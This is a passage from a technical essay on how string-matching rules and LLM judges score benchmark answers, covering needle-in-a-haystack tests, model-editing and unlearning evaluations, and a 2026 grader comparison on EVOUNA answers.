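Evaluators can also repeat Chen and colleagues' experiment by running one of their own systems with a terse prompt and a wordier one. If changing the prompt moves F1 by 20 points, a 5-point lead over a system with a different prompt is not evidence of better memory.

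## Hidden codes and single-name answers: where containment works

LoCoMo's scores depended on wording because people and models can express the same answer in many ways. Containment is much more reliable when an answer has only one form and the model writes little else. The needle-in-a-haystack test comes closest to meeting these two conditions.

### A sentence hidden in a long text

The needle-in-a-haystack test measures whether a model can find one sentence in a long text. An evaluator hides the sentence (the needle) in unrelated text (the haystack), gives the model the full text and asks a question whose answer is in the needle. Repeating this with longer texts, and with the needle at different depths, shows where the model starts to miss it.

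Greg Kamradt published the test in 2023. *Compress, Gather, and Recompute* (Song, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2025) uses it and describes a haystack of essays by Paul Graham, a programmer and investor. The model has to name the best thing to do in San Francisco, which, according to the needle, is to "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day".

Evaluators have to decide how much of that sentence a response must repeat. Song and colleagues require all three of "eat a sandwich", "sit in Dolores Park" and "a sunny day". Michalak and Abreu (2025) give partial credit in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*. A response earns 1 point for "eat a sandwich", 1 for "sunny day", and half a point each for "Dolores Park" and "sit in Dolores Park". Copying the whole needle earns 5. They added a 4-point score after noticing that a model had corrected the needle's grammar, from "is eat"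 to "is to eat", and got only 3 points.

The table applies both rules to the needle, its corrected version and four made-up responses.

| Response | Correct? | All three phrases | Points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The needle, word for word | yes | pass | 5 |
| The needle with its grammar corrected | yes | pass | 4 |
| You should eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. | yes | pass | 3 |
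| I suggest eating a sandwich and sitting in Dolores Park on a sunny day. | yes | fail | 1.5 |
| Go to the beach on a sunny day. | no | fail | 1 |
| Never eat a sandwich or sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. | no | pass | 3 |

A response fails the three-phrase rule if it changes "eat" to "eating", while the last response passes despite giving the opposite advice. Michalak and Abreu's prompt asks for the sentence "word by word", so they can reasonably reserve full marks for an exact copy. But they report the average score, as a percentage of 5, as accuracy. The small model RecurrentGemma-2B scored 50.3%, which could mean that it copied about half of the needles perfectly or that it gave a partial answer every time. They print a response from an altered model that repeats the needle, adds "on a sunny day" a second time and then calls the whole thing a joke. It gets 5 points under their rule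 because it contains the full needle.

Kamradt's own version uses an LLM judge. Its scale, reproduced on Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)* page, gives 1 to an unrelated answer, 3 to one with minor relevance, 5 to a relevant answer with inaccuracies, 7 to one with minor omissions and 10 to a completely accurate answer. A good judge would give 10 to all four correct responses in the table, because it grades their meaning. But an LLM judge's grades depend on the model used, and *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) found sharp differences in document similarity scores even between versions of the same model.

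### Random codes

The San Francisco needle has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen it in training and could answer without finding it. A random code avoids this and can be written in only one way. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hides the sentence "The secret passphrase is CODE" in public-domain books, where CODE is five random letters and digits. A response is correct if it contains the code.

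A model has almost no chance of guessing it. If upper and lower case count as the same, each character has 36 possible values, and the number of codes is

$$36^5 = 60{,}466{,}176$$

A guess therefore succeeds about once in 60 million attempts. If case matters, there are $62^5$ codes, or about 916 million. On a test of 1,000 questions, guessing would get about 100 right if the answers were single digits and almost certainly none if they were codes.

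Containment makes short answers even easier to match by chance, because every extra number in a response is another guess. If the answer is a single digit and a response includes $k$ random digits, the chance that they include the right one is $1-0.9^k$, which is 41% for five digits and 65% for ten. A numbered list of five steps contains the digits 1 to 5 whatever the model's answer is. By contrast, a response of 1,000 random letters and digits would contain a given five-character code only about once in 61,000 tries.

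Since guessing adds nothing, a score of zero means the model never produced the code. Bayram used this to study attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on. One model found the code every time, but never found it after he switched off 87 heads he had identified as important for retrieval. Switching off 87 random heads had no effect. If the answers had been single digits, the damaged model might still have scored about 10% by luck.

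*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses a much longer code, a random UUID (a 36-character identifier that software uses to label records). Five characters are already enough to rule out guessing, so a longer code mainly gives the model more chances to make a copying error. If the rule requires the whole code, a response with one wrong character scores zero even though the model found the right sentence.

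A model could still pass by copying out the whole haystack, so response length matters too. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025), which tests a way of compressing a model's working memory, prints a prompt from RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks. The needle is a "special magic number". The prompt supplies the start of the answer, so the model only has to add the number, and the response is limited to 128 tokens. Even the shorter haystacks have about 8,000 tokens, so a response could copy less than 2% of the text.

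### An audit of 200 trivia answers

Trivia answers can vary more in wording. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) studied how misleading text in a prompt affects a model's answers to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and NQ. They told seven models to answer in one to three words and scored the responses by containment.

They then checked 200 randomly chosen answers by hand and found no errors in the containment scores. No model had mentioned a right answer in order to deny it or used a valid alias missing from the references. Wrong answers usually named something completely different, such as "Birmingham" for Judi Dench's birthplace.

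Finding no errors in 200 answers doesn't mean that the rule never makes any. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing 200 correct marks in a row is $(1-p)^{200}$. The largest rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

The audit is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, or 45 errors in the 3,000 questions that Fastowski and colleagues used. The upper limit on the false acceptance rate is higher, because only accepted answers count towards it. If containment had accepted 100 of the 200 audited answers, up to 3% of the accepted answers could be wrong. Fastowski and colleagues don't report how many containment accepted.

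Even an error rate of 1.5% would be far lower than in the check by Feng and colleagues, where containment misjudged 21 of 141 short answers (15%), mostly by rejecting correct ones. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Fastowski and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had already answered correctly without the misleading text. This removes many questions where the model's usual wording doesn't match the reference answer, and those are the most likely to cause false rejections. They also scored the most common of ten responses, which reduces the effect of occasional odd wording. If the audited answers came from these filtered questions, containment would probably make more errors on a whole benchmark.

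### Whole-number answers in a Korean exam

Containment works poorly for mathematics because a worked solution contains many numbers besides the answer. String matching can still work if a program first extracts the final answer. Park, Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *KCSAT-ML* on mathematics questions from South Korea's national college entrance exam.

They scored every response with an LLM judge, GPT-5, which saw the reference answer. To check the judge, they had a program use exact match to score the same responses on the 227 questions whose answers are whole numbers. The program could extract an answer from 70,431 of the 95,072 responses to these questions (74.1%), and on those it agreed with the judge 99.31% of the time.

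| Where the program found the answer | Responses | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The response was only the answer | 10,483 | 99.98% |
| Inside the typesetting command `\boxed` | 34,499 | 99.95% |
| In a phrase that announces an answer | 13,343 | 98.89% |
| On the last line | 12,106 | 97.40% |

Of the 483 disagreements between the program and the judge, 463 came from responses where the program took the answer from an answer phrase or the last line and had to select which number to use. It typically picked an intermediate result from a long solution, while the judge used the final answer. When the answer stood alone or in a box, the two disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 responses.

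Longer responses lowered agreement only because they made the program guess more often. When the models reasoned at length, the program relied on answer phrases and last lines for 46% of the responses it could score, compared with 26% otherwise, and overall agreement was half a point lower. For bare and boxed answers, agreement was nearly the same with and without long reasoning.

The judge accepted 351 answers that the program rejected, and rejected 132 that the program accepted. Average accuracy on the responses that both scored therefore differs by only 0.3 points between the two methods. Nobody marked these responses by hand, but the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistake when comparing two whole numbers.

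The larger problem is the 24,641 responses from which the program could extract nothing. A benchmark that counted them all as wrong would penalise any correct answers among them. The check also left out the exam's 112 other questions. Most of these have fractions or algebraic expressions as answers, and they are the main reason Park and colleagues use a judge.

### When a string rule is safe

String rules worked in these cases because of three conditions:

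- **A unique string.** The answer has one usual form and is unlikely to appear by accident. A random code meets this condition completely, and a person's name meets it only if the reference list includes the other names people use.
- **A short, forced format.** The model gives only the answer or puts it in a marked place, so the program doesn't search through reasoning, lists or copied text.
- **No plausible wrong answer that contains the right one.** "Birmingham" doesn't contain "York", but "New York" does.

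Whether a wrong answer is plausible depends on the question as well as the reference. Fastowski and colleagues ask where *in England* Dench was born, so a model is very unlikely to answer "New York", which contains the correct answer, "York". With whole numbers, a plausible wrong answer can contain the reference, as "15" contains "5". Park and colleagues avoided this by comparing the entire extracted number.

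An evaluator can check for some of these problems before running a model. If one question's reference answer appears inside another's, a model could plausibly give the longer answer to the first question, and containment would mark it correct. Exact match on a short answer is safer in that case.

### Finding a sentence and reasoning with it

Even a reliable match shows only that the model produced the string. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* describes the needle test as a simplified "copy-paste" scenario. To study reasoning, it uses HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts.

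Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the two abilities separately in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted invented facts about fictional characters into text from Balzac's novel series *La Comédie Humaine*. Some questions asked for a fact as stated, and others required a conclusion from one or more facts. The table shows accuracy averaged over different text lengths and depths of the inserted facts.

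| Model | Stated facts | Conclusions from facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 58.5% |

An LLM judge marked the answers, and it agreed with a person on 59 of the 60 answers checked. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili argue that tests with a single needle overestimate how well models use long texts. Their results support this strongly for Claude Haiku, which lost 20 points when it had to draw a conclusion, and weakly for DeepSeek, which lost 6. The other two models did about equally well on both kinds of question. A model with a high needle score may therefore also reason well, but an evaluator has to test its reasoning separately to know.

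Keyword rules are even weaker evidence of reasoning, because a response can contain the expected terms and still reach the wrong conclusion. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) measured how often this happens when models judge whether financial transactions involve money laundering. A program checked 1,000 written explanations for the names of relevant features, laundering patterns and supporting signs, and required at least two of each. It passed 84.5% of explanations with a correct verdict and 56.2% of those with a wrong one. Of the 695 that passed, 298 (43%) had the wrong verdict. The sample deliberately included many wrong verdicts, so that share would be lower for more accurate models.

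## New facts added to a model: stating them and using them

A needle test puts a fact in the prompt, where the model can copy it. Researchers also add facts to the model itself, to correct a mistake, bring the model up to date or teach it a company's documents. Some edit the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training. ROME and MEMIT, two widely used methods, change only the weights that seem to hold a fact, while MEND trains a second network to compute the change. Other researchers continue the model's training on documents that state the new facts, or on questions and answers that another model has written from those documents. A third approach leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a memory, an extra store of numbers that the model uses as it processes text.

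Most tests then ask for the new fact and look for its string in the response.

### Correct answers that exact match rejects

Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Writability and the Pathway*, tested their scoring rules on a model whose prompt contained the answer. For each of 50 invented facts, they gave GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, a statement such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380" and then asked a question about it, such as what year Altherion was founded.

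| Rule | Responses credited, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 2 |
| The response begins with the reference answer | 5 |
| The reference answer appears as a whole word or phrase | 49 |

One response, "In 1380.", failed exact match only because of the word "In", since the clean-up removed the full stop. GPT-2 didn't need to remember anything here, so its score of 2 out of 50 reflects only how it words its answers.

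In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues attached a memory to GPT-2 and trained it on the same 50 sentences. The memory looks up its entries by the last two or three tokens of the text, and a set of shared weights turns those entries into something the model can use. In some versions they trained only the entries, and in others they also trained the shared weights. Every version could then complete all 50 sentences, but when asked for the same facts as questions, every version scored zero on exact match. The string search found the right answer in 5.3% of responses when they had trained only the entries, and in 28.7% when they had also trained the shared weights.

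Exact match hid that difference. When asked which place Cindervale is the capital of, the entries-only versions answered "the province of the Northern Provinces", while the others correctly answered "the province of Elmark". All the versions answered in a full sentence, so they all scored zero.

For this reason, *EmbGen* (Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues, 2026), which adds facts by training on generated questions and answers, uses an LLM judge alongside word overlap. It counts an answer as correct only if the answer is factually strong and at least adequately complete.

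### Facts a model can recognise but doesn't write

A better matching rule can't help if the model never writes the answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models hold more facts than they write, using facts from ordinary training rather than inserted ones. The study used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions with a single clear answer, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product.

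For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had an LLM judge mark them. They added the reference answer if it wasn't in the sample, then scored every answer in several ways. Some scores used only the probabilities that the model gives to words. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is correct. They had trained the probe on other questions.

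Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs, each made up of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct one gets the higher score. If $A$ is the set of correct answers, $B$ the set of incorrect ones and $S$ the score,

$$K=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a)>S(b)}{|A|\times|B|}$$

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and the shared name misled Google's Gemma-2-9B.

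| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them puts "Volvo" above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K$ is 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so its $K$ is 1.

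Over all the questions, $K$ was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on word probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9%, the model never wrote the correct answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. A string test would score that 9% as zero no matter how many times an evaluator repeated it.

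This is good evidence that the models store something about these answers, but picking the right name from a list is easier than recalling it. The added answers also came from a database, while the wrong ones came from the model, and the probe may have picked up on that difference. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether the models could use the facts, and their definition of knowledge excludes related facts.

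In their check of the graders, exact match accepted no wrong answers but recognized only 19% to 40% of the correct ones, depending on the type of question. Its overall accuracy was still above 98%, because nearly all the answers were wrong. The LLM judge recognized every correct answer.

### Tests that supply part of the answer

Evaluations of model editing have mostly overstated how well it works. Papers on editing methods reported success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong, inserted the correct answers one at a time, and tested the model as an ordinary question-answering benchmark would. The six methods they tested had an average success rate of 38.5%.

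Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing. Normally, a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones it has already written. In teacher forcing, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question and has the model predict all the answer's tokens in one pass. Each prediction is therefore based on the correct preceding tokens, even if the model would have written something else.

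Suppose researchers insert the fact that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola, and suppose that "Horacio" and "Coppola" are one token each. When the edited model generates text freely, it writes "Walter Gropius". Under teacher forcing, it gets the first token wrong, but the program then supplies "Horacio", which makes "Coppola" easy to predict. The usual score is the share of tokens that match, so the model gets 50% even though the answer it generates freely is completely wrong.

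Teacher forcing also gives the model the length of the expected answer. Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions. The table shows success rates in per cent, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M retrains part of the model, while GRACE and WISE attach a memory to it.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
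| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Let the model write its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Use an LLM judge instead of the share of matching tokens | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The last change lowered scores the most for every method except GRACE, by 18 to 37 points, although teacher forcing has received most of the attention. The edited models often wrote the inserted answer and then kept writing. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, another wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The usual test would have cut both responses off after the inserted answer and accepted them. Containment would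 also accept both because they include the inserted string. The first response is arguably correct but badly written, so some of the drop reflects poor writing rather than a missing fact.

The results were much worse when Yang and colleagues inserted 1,000 facts one after another into the same model. Average success was 40.5% for FT-M and 9.3% for the other methods.

Other editing tests require even less than a matching string. One common measure, described in *Beyond Local Edits* (2026), counts an edit as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one. A new answer with a probability of 0.2% passes if the old one has 0.1%, although the model will almost certainly write something else. Gao and colleagues tested larger models by measuring whether the first token of the new answer became the most probable token. It did for all 132 answers, but for 39 of them it had already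 ranked first before the edit, and in one case the top token was only white space. Practice has begun to change, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure.

### Writing the new answer but choosing the old one

A model can also write the inserted answer but still choose its old one when it sees both. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of three editing methods, then gave the model multiple-choice questions that listed both the old and new answers. The figures are percentages.

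| Method | Exact match with teacher forcing | Exact match without it | Chose the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

Teacher forcing raised the score of an unedited model by nearly 28 points, as the first row shows.

RLEdit and UltraEdit made the model write the new answers far more often but hardly changed which answer it chose on the multiple-choice test. AlphaEdit changed both, though it also lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks the most. According to the paper's text, models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose the new answer less often than the unedited model, which doesn't match these rates. Gu and colleagues ran the test both with and without an "uncertain" option, which may explain the mismatch. Either way, the gap between AlphaEdit and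 RLEdit was large on the multiple-choice test but under six points on exact match.

### The right string for the wrong reason

A model can also produce a match if it has learned what kind of answer to give but not which answer belongs to which subject. Gao and colleagues tested for this by asking their trained versions of GPT-2 about 50 other invented subjects not mentioned in training. The versions with trained shared weights gave an answer that belonged to another subject in 31.3% of these responses, about as often as they gave the right answer for the subjects they had been trained on (28.7%).

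Guessing without using the subject would have scored higher than either. The invented facts use seven relations, such as "was designed by the architect", and many answers repeat. Always giving the relation's most common trained answer gets 19 of the 50 trained facts right (38%) and 13 of the 50 untrained ones.

Gao and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 13 trained facts whose answers never occurred among the untrained subjects. Scored by string search, the entries-only versions got none of them right, and the versions with trained shared weights got four. This is some evidence of real learning, but 13 facts is a very small sample. Giving every subject its own answer, as needle tests do with random codes, would have avoided the overlap.

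### Questions about consequences

A model that has learned that Keir Starmer is prime minister of the UK should also be able to answer that the prime minister belongs to the Labour Party. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of such follow-up questions, and found that edited models often answer them incorrectly. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best.

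*MQuAKE* (2023) tests edited models on multi-hop questions, which require chaining two or more facts. Researchers edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to reflect real changes in the world. The model then repeated the new facts almost perfectly under every editing method except ordinary further training, but it did much worse on multi-hop questions than before the editing. It improved considerably when it wrote out its reasoning first, which suggests that it could recall the new facts but had trouble using them without writing out the steps.

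Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found in *PropMEND* that many answers to RippleEdits questions already appear in the inserted sentence, so a model can answer correctly by repeating it. They split the questions by whether the answer appears there and had GPT-4o-mini judge a small Llama model's answers. Their own method, also called PropMEND, trains MEND's second network on follow-up questions.

| Method | Answer appears in the inserted sentence (1,373 questions) | Answer does not appear in it (1,586 questions) |
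|---|---|---|
| No new fact | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Further training on the sentence | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| Sentence placed in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |

Further training on the sentence raised the model's score from about 10% to 39% over both columns. But the whole gain came from questions whose answer was in the sentence. On the others, the model did slightly worse than if it had never seen the new fact.

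The string rule for RippleEdits adds another source of error because it searches the question as well as the response. If the question is "What is the official language of French Guiana?" and the reference answer is "French", a model would be marked correct even if it wrote nothing.

A model may score low on the harder questions because it doesn't know the other fact they need, such as the name of the prime minister's sister, rather than because it failed to use the new fact. The original evaluation left out questions whose other facts the model didn't know, but this gave each model a different test. Liu and colleagues kept all the questions and built a second benchmark, Controlled RippleEdit, around well-known entities such as countries, languages and companies. An inserted text might state that the fictional Adam Jacobson was born in the United States and spent most of his adult life in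 South Korea. The model then has to name the capital of the country where he spent most of his adult life.

The model in this test, a small Qwen, correctly answered 91.2% of the plain questions, such as what the capital of South Korea is, so it mostly had the other facts it needed. The next table gives its scores on the questions about consequences.

| Method | Entities and relations that PropMEND had trained on | New entities and relations |
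|---|---|---|
| No new fact | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| Further training on the text | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 17.7 |
| Text placed in the prompt | 63.1 | 51.9 |

PropMEND does as well as prompting on familiar kinds of question but far worse on new ones. A much larger version trained on more data scored 98.5% on the familiar kinds but only 17.8% on the new ones. PropMEND seems to have learned to pass on particular kinds of fact, and a test with only familiar kinds of question would have made this look like a general ability.

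A wrong answer to a multi-hop question doesn't show which step failed. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore tests the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combination separately. *PokeMQA* (2023) requires every intermediate answer to be correct, which rules out lucky guesses, but a model could reach the right answer by another route and get no credit.

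### Rubrics that give no credit for the topic

Sometimes the evaluator has to find out which facts were inserted. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) studied models that earlier researchers had trained on documents full of false facts about five topics, including cake baking and drug approval. They had each model continue an empty or nearly empty text, such as "The", while strengthening its preference for words it favoured more than the original model did. A language model summarised 50 of the resulting texts, and a grader compared the summary with the list of inserted facts.

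A summary that only mentions baking techniques would pass a search for topic words, but it shows little about what the model learned. The grader's scale runs from 1 to 5, and topic vocabulary alone earns at most 2. A score of 4 requires two to four specific names, numbers or mechanisms, and a 5 requires at least five. The new method averaged 4 or more in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and topic. An older method, which reads the model's internal state, averaged 2.42, so it recovered little beyond the topic.

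The same language model wrote and graded the summaries, but the results held up when a different model wrote them. A high score still shows only that the trained model has stored the details. The texts also kept mentioning Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an expert who doesn't exist. The language model that wrote the training documents had included her in documents on all five topics, and the trained models had learned about her along with the false facts.

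### What a test of use needs

Testing knowledge integration, a model's ability to use a fact beyond repeating its wording, requires several questions for each inserted fact. The table shows a possible set for Adam Jacobson's years in South Korea. Maria Keller is a made-up person whom the inserted text doesn't mention.

| Question | Expected answer | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Jacobson spent most of his adult life in … | South Korea | Whether the model can repeat the sentence |
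| Where did Adam Jacobson live for most of his career? | South Korea | Whether it can find the fact from different wording |
| What is the capital of South Korea? | Seoul | Whether it has the other fact it needs |
| What is the capital of the country where Adam Jacobson spent his adult life? | Seoul | Whether it can combine the two |
| What is the capital of the country where Maria Keller spent her adult life? | The model doesn't know | Whether it says "Seoul" regardless of the person |

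"Seoul" doesn't appear in the inserted text or in the combined question, so the model can't copy it. The model has to generate the answer itself, including where it ends. A string rule can score most of these answers if the model must answer briefly, but the last row needs a rule or a judge that recognises the many ways of saying "I don't know".

Two comparisons make the scores easier to interpret. Testing the model before the change shows how many answers it can guess, and testing that same model with the text in its prompt shows how well it reasons when it has the fact. If it fails even then, the questions may be too hard for it. Testing kinds of consequence that the method wasn't trained on guards against the problem with PropMEND.

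### Removing facts

Developers also try to make models forget information, such as personal data or the text of copyrighted books, which is called unlearning. Here a low score counts as success, so a false rejection makes the removal look better than it was, and a false acceptance makes it look worse.

TOFU and MUSE, both from 2024, are widely used benchmarks. TOFU has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Developers train a model on all the authors, remove some of them from the model, and compare the result with a model trained without those authors. MUSE does something similar with news articles and the Harry Potter books, and separately tests whether the model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content.

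Both use versions of ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Its recall is

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall}(r,a)=\frac{\text{LCS}(r,a)}{|a|}$$

where $\text{LCS}$ is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference answer about an invented author is "Her father works as a florist in Bergen", which has eight words.

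| Response after removal | Does the model still have the fact? | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|
| Her father works as a florist in Bergen. | yes | 1.00 |
| He sells flowers for a living. | yes | 0.13 |
| Her father works as a plumber in Bergen. | no, apart from the city | 0.88 |

The second response shares only the word "a" with the reference, so the benchmark would record the florist as almost completely forgotten. The third has lost the father's job but scores nearly full marks. Training a model to stop producing the original wording could therefore lower the score a lot without removing the fact. This is less of a problem for MUSE's word-for-word test, where the aim is to stop the model from reproducing the text.

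TOFU also compares the probability of a reworded correct answer with the probabilities of wrong ones, so it depends less on the wording of a single response. But Gekhman and colleagues found that a model's word probabilities can rank a correct answer very low even when its internal state still indicates that the answer is correct. They also cite earlier studies suggesting that a model may still encode a fact that further training has stopped it from recalling.

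Overwriting an answer doesn't reliably remove it either. Gu and colleagues replaced their 1,000 inserted facts with false ones and repeated the multiple-choice test. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, the model chose the latest answer only about 8% of the time. With all three methods, it often went back to the answer it had given before any editing.

Testing whether a fact has been removed therefore requires more kinds of questions than testing whether one has been added. Evaluators can reword the question, sample many answers, offer the old answer as one of several choices, and ask about consequences, such as which of the author's parents would know how to keep cut roses fresh. If the model does better on any of these than a model that never learned the fact, it probably retains some of the fact.

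## Regraded answers in 2026: string rules against language-model judges

How much a scoring rule distorts a benchmark depends on how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. Most of the studies above measured only one of these rates, or measured both on small samples. Feng and colleagues, whose check of 141 short answers appeared in the first section, later measured both rates for string rules and LLM judges on the same set of answers.

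### 998 answers and nine graders

Feng and colleagues drew 998 answers from EVOUNA, a 2023 collection of answers that five systems (FiD, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and New Bing) gave to questions from NQ and TriviaQA. Each answer in EVOUNA has a label for whether it agrees with the reference answers, and about half of the 998 have each label.

The team scored every answer with its own grader, FactForm, and eight existing graders, which ranged from exact match to LLM judges. It sealed the scores before anyone labelled an answer by hand. People then labelled 400 answers, made up of all 167 on which FactForm had disagreed with at least one of the three LLM judges and 233 drawn at random from the other 831. Each randomly drawn answer counts as about 3.6 answers (831/233) in the calculations.

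Two annotators saw only each question and its answer, and looked up the facts themselves. A third settled their 44 disagreements. They marked 272 answers correct and 112 wrong, and set aside 16 that were refusals or that they could not judge. The first two annotators agreed much better on the random answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.85) than on the answers where the graders disagreed (0.50), so the labels for the second group are less certain.

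By these labels, about 30% of the answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect were factually right, and about 4% of those it marks correct were wrong. The table gives the error rates for six of the graders. Because some graders give partial credit, false acceptance is the average credit given to a wrong answer, and false rejection is the average credit withheld from a correct one.

| Grader | False acceptance | False rejection | Average of the two |
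|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 |
| LLM judge with references, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

On EVOUNA, exact match rejected 82% of the correct answers, compared with 42% in the check of 141. The prompt in that check asked for only a concise answer, while EVOUNA has full-sentence answers like "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus." Containment ignores the surrounding sentence, but it still rejected more than a quarter of the correct answers. BEM, the small model trained to recognise equivalent answers, was too lenient and awarded wrong answers an average of 40% of full credit.

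The LLM judge grades by meaning, but it still rejected a fifth of the correct answers. Its prompt restricted it to the reference list as evidence.

### How FactForm grades an answer

The Ohio answer is a case of this. The references are "Cleveland, Ohio" and variants of it, including the misspelling "Clevelnad", but Columbus has since overtaken Cleveland. Exact match and the judge both gave the answer zero. FactForm gave it 1.00, by these steps:

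1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, and a program keeps about 4,000 characters of the passages found. A second call turns them into a short factual note, or reports that they don't settle the question.
2. The judge reads the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with fixed options. It first records whether the answer commits to one candidate, offers several (0.25) or gives none (0).
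3. It compares a committed answer with the references. An answer that means the same as a reference, or is more precise and consistent with it, gets 1, whatever the note contains.
4. For any other answer the note decides, with 1 if it supports the answer and 0 if it contradicts it.
5. If the note doesn't settle the matter, a less precise answer gets 0.85 and an incomplete one 0.6. For a different answer, the judge falls back on its own knowledge and gives 0.75 for correct, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for incorrect.
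6. A false statement about the very thing asked cuts the score to a quarter, even after a reference match.

A program turns the form into a score $B$ and mixes in a little of the judge's own estimate $h$ that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer:

$$s=0.9B+0.1h$$

The search doesn't use the answer under review, so the evidence can't be biased towards it. The Ohio answer matched no reference, but the note supported it, so $B$ was 1.

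Trusting a reference match seems safe: FactForm found one for 55% of the answers, and people judged 98% of those correct. The notes are less reliable. When an answer matched no reference but the note supported it, people judged 81% correct. One question asks which number on the Beaufort scale of wind strength equates to a gale. The reference is 8, but an answer of 9 scored 0.98 because the note loosely described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9. FactForm can also be too literal. It gave 0.02 to "New Zealand Cricket" for the team nicknamed the Black Caps, an answer the annotators accepted.

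Feng and colleagues designed FactForm, so their comparison isn't neutral. To guard against bias, they fixed the grader, the analysis code and the criteria for success before any labels existed. FactForm's lead still depends on the references and the judge model. On answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA, FactForm's average error was 0.156, against 0.316 to 0.346 for the three reference-based judges. On answers marked correct, the judge in the table had a lower average error than FactForm, 0.192 against 0.244.

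The figures above all use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge model. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's error was 0.071 and the judges' was about 0.05 on the 285 answers that FactForm and the three judges had all scored, but this difference is within the noise. FactForm costs about four times as much per answer as the judges. An evaluator with a complete and current reference list gains little from FactForm.

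### What the error rates do to a score

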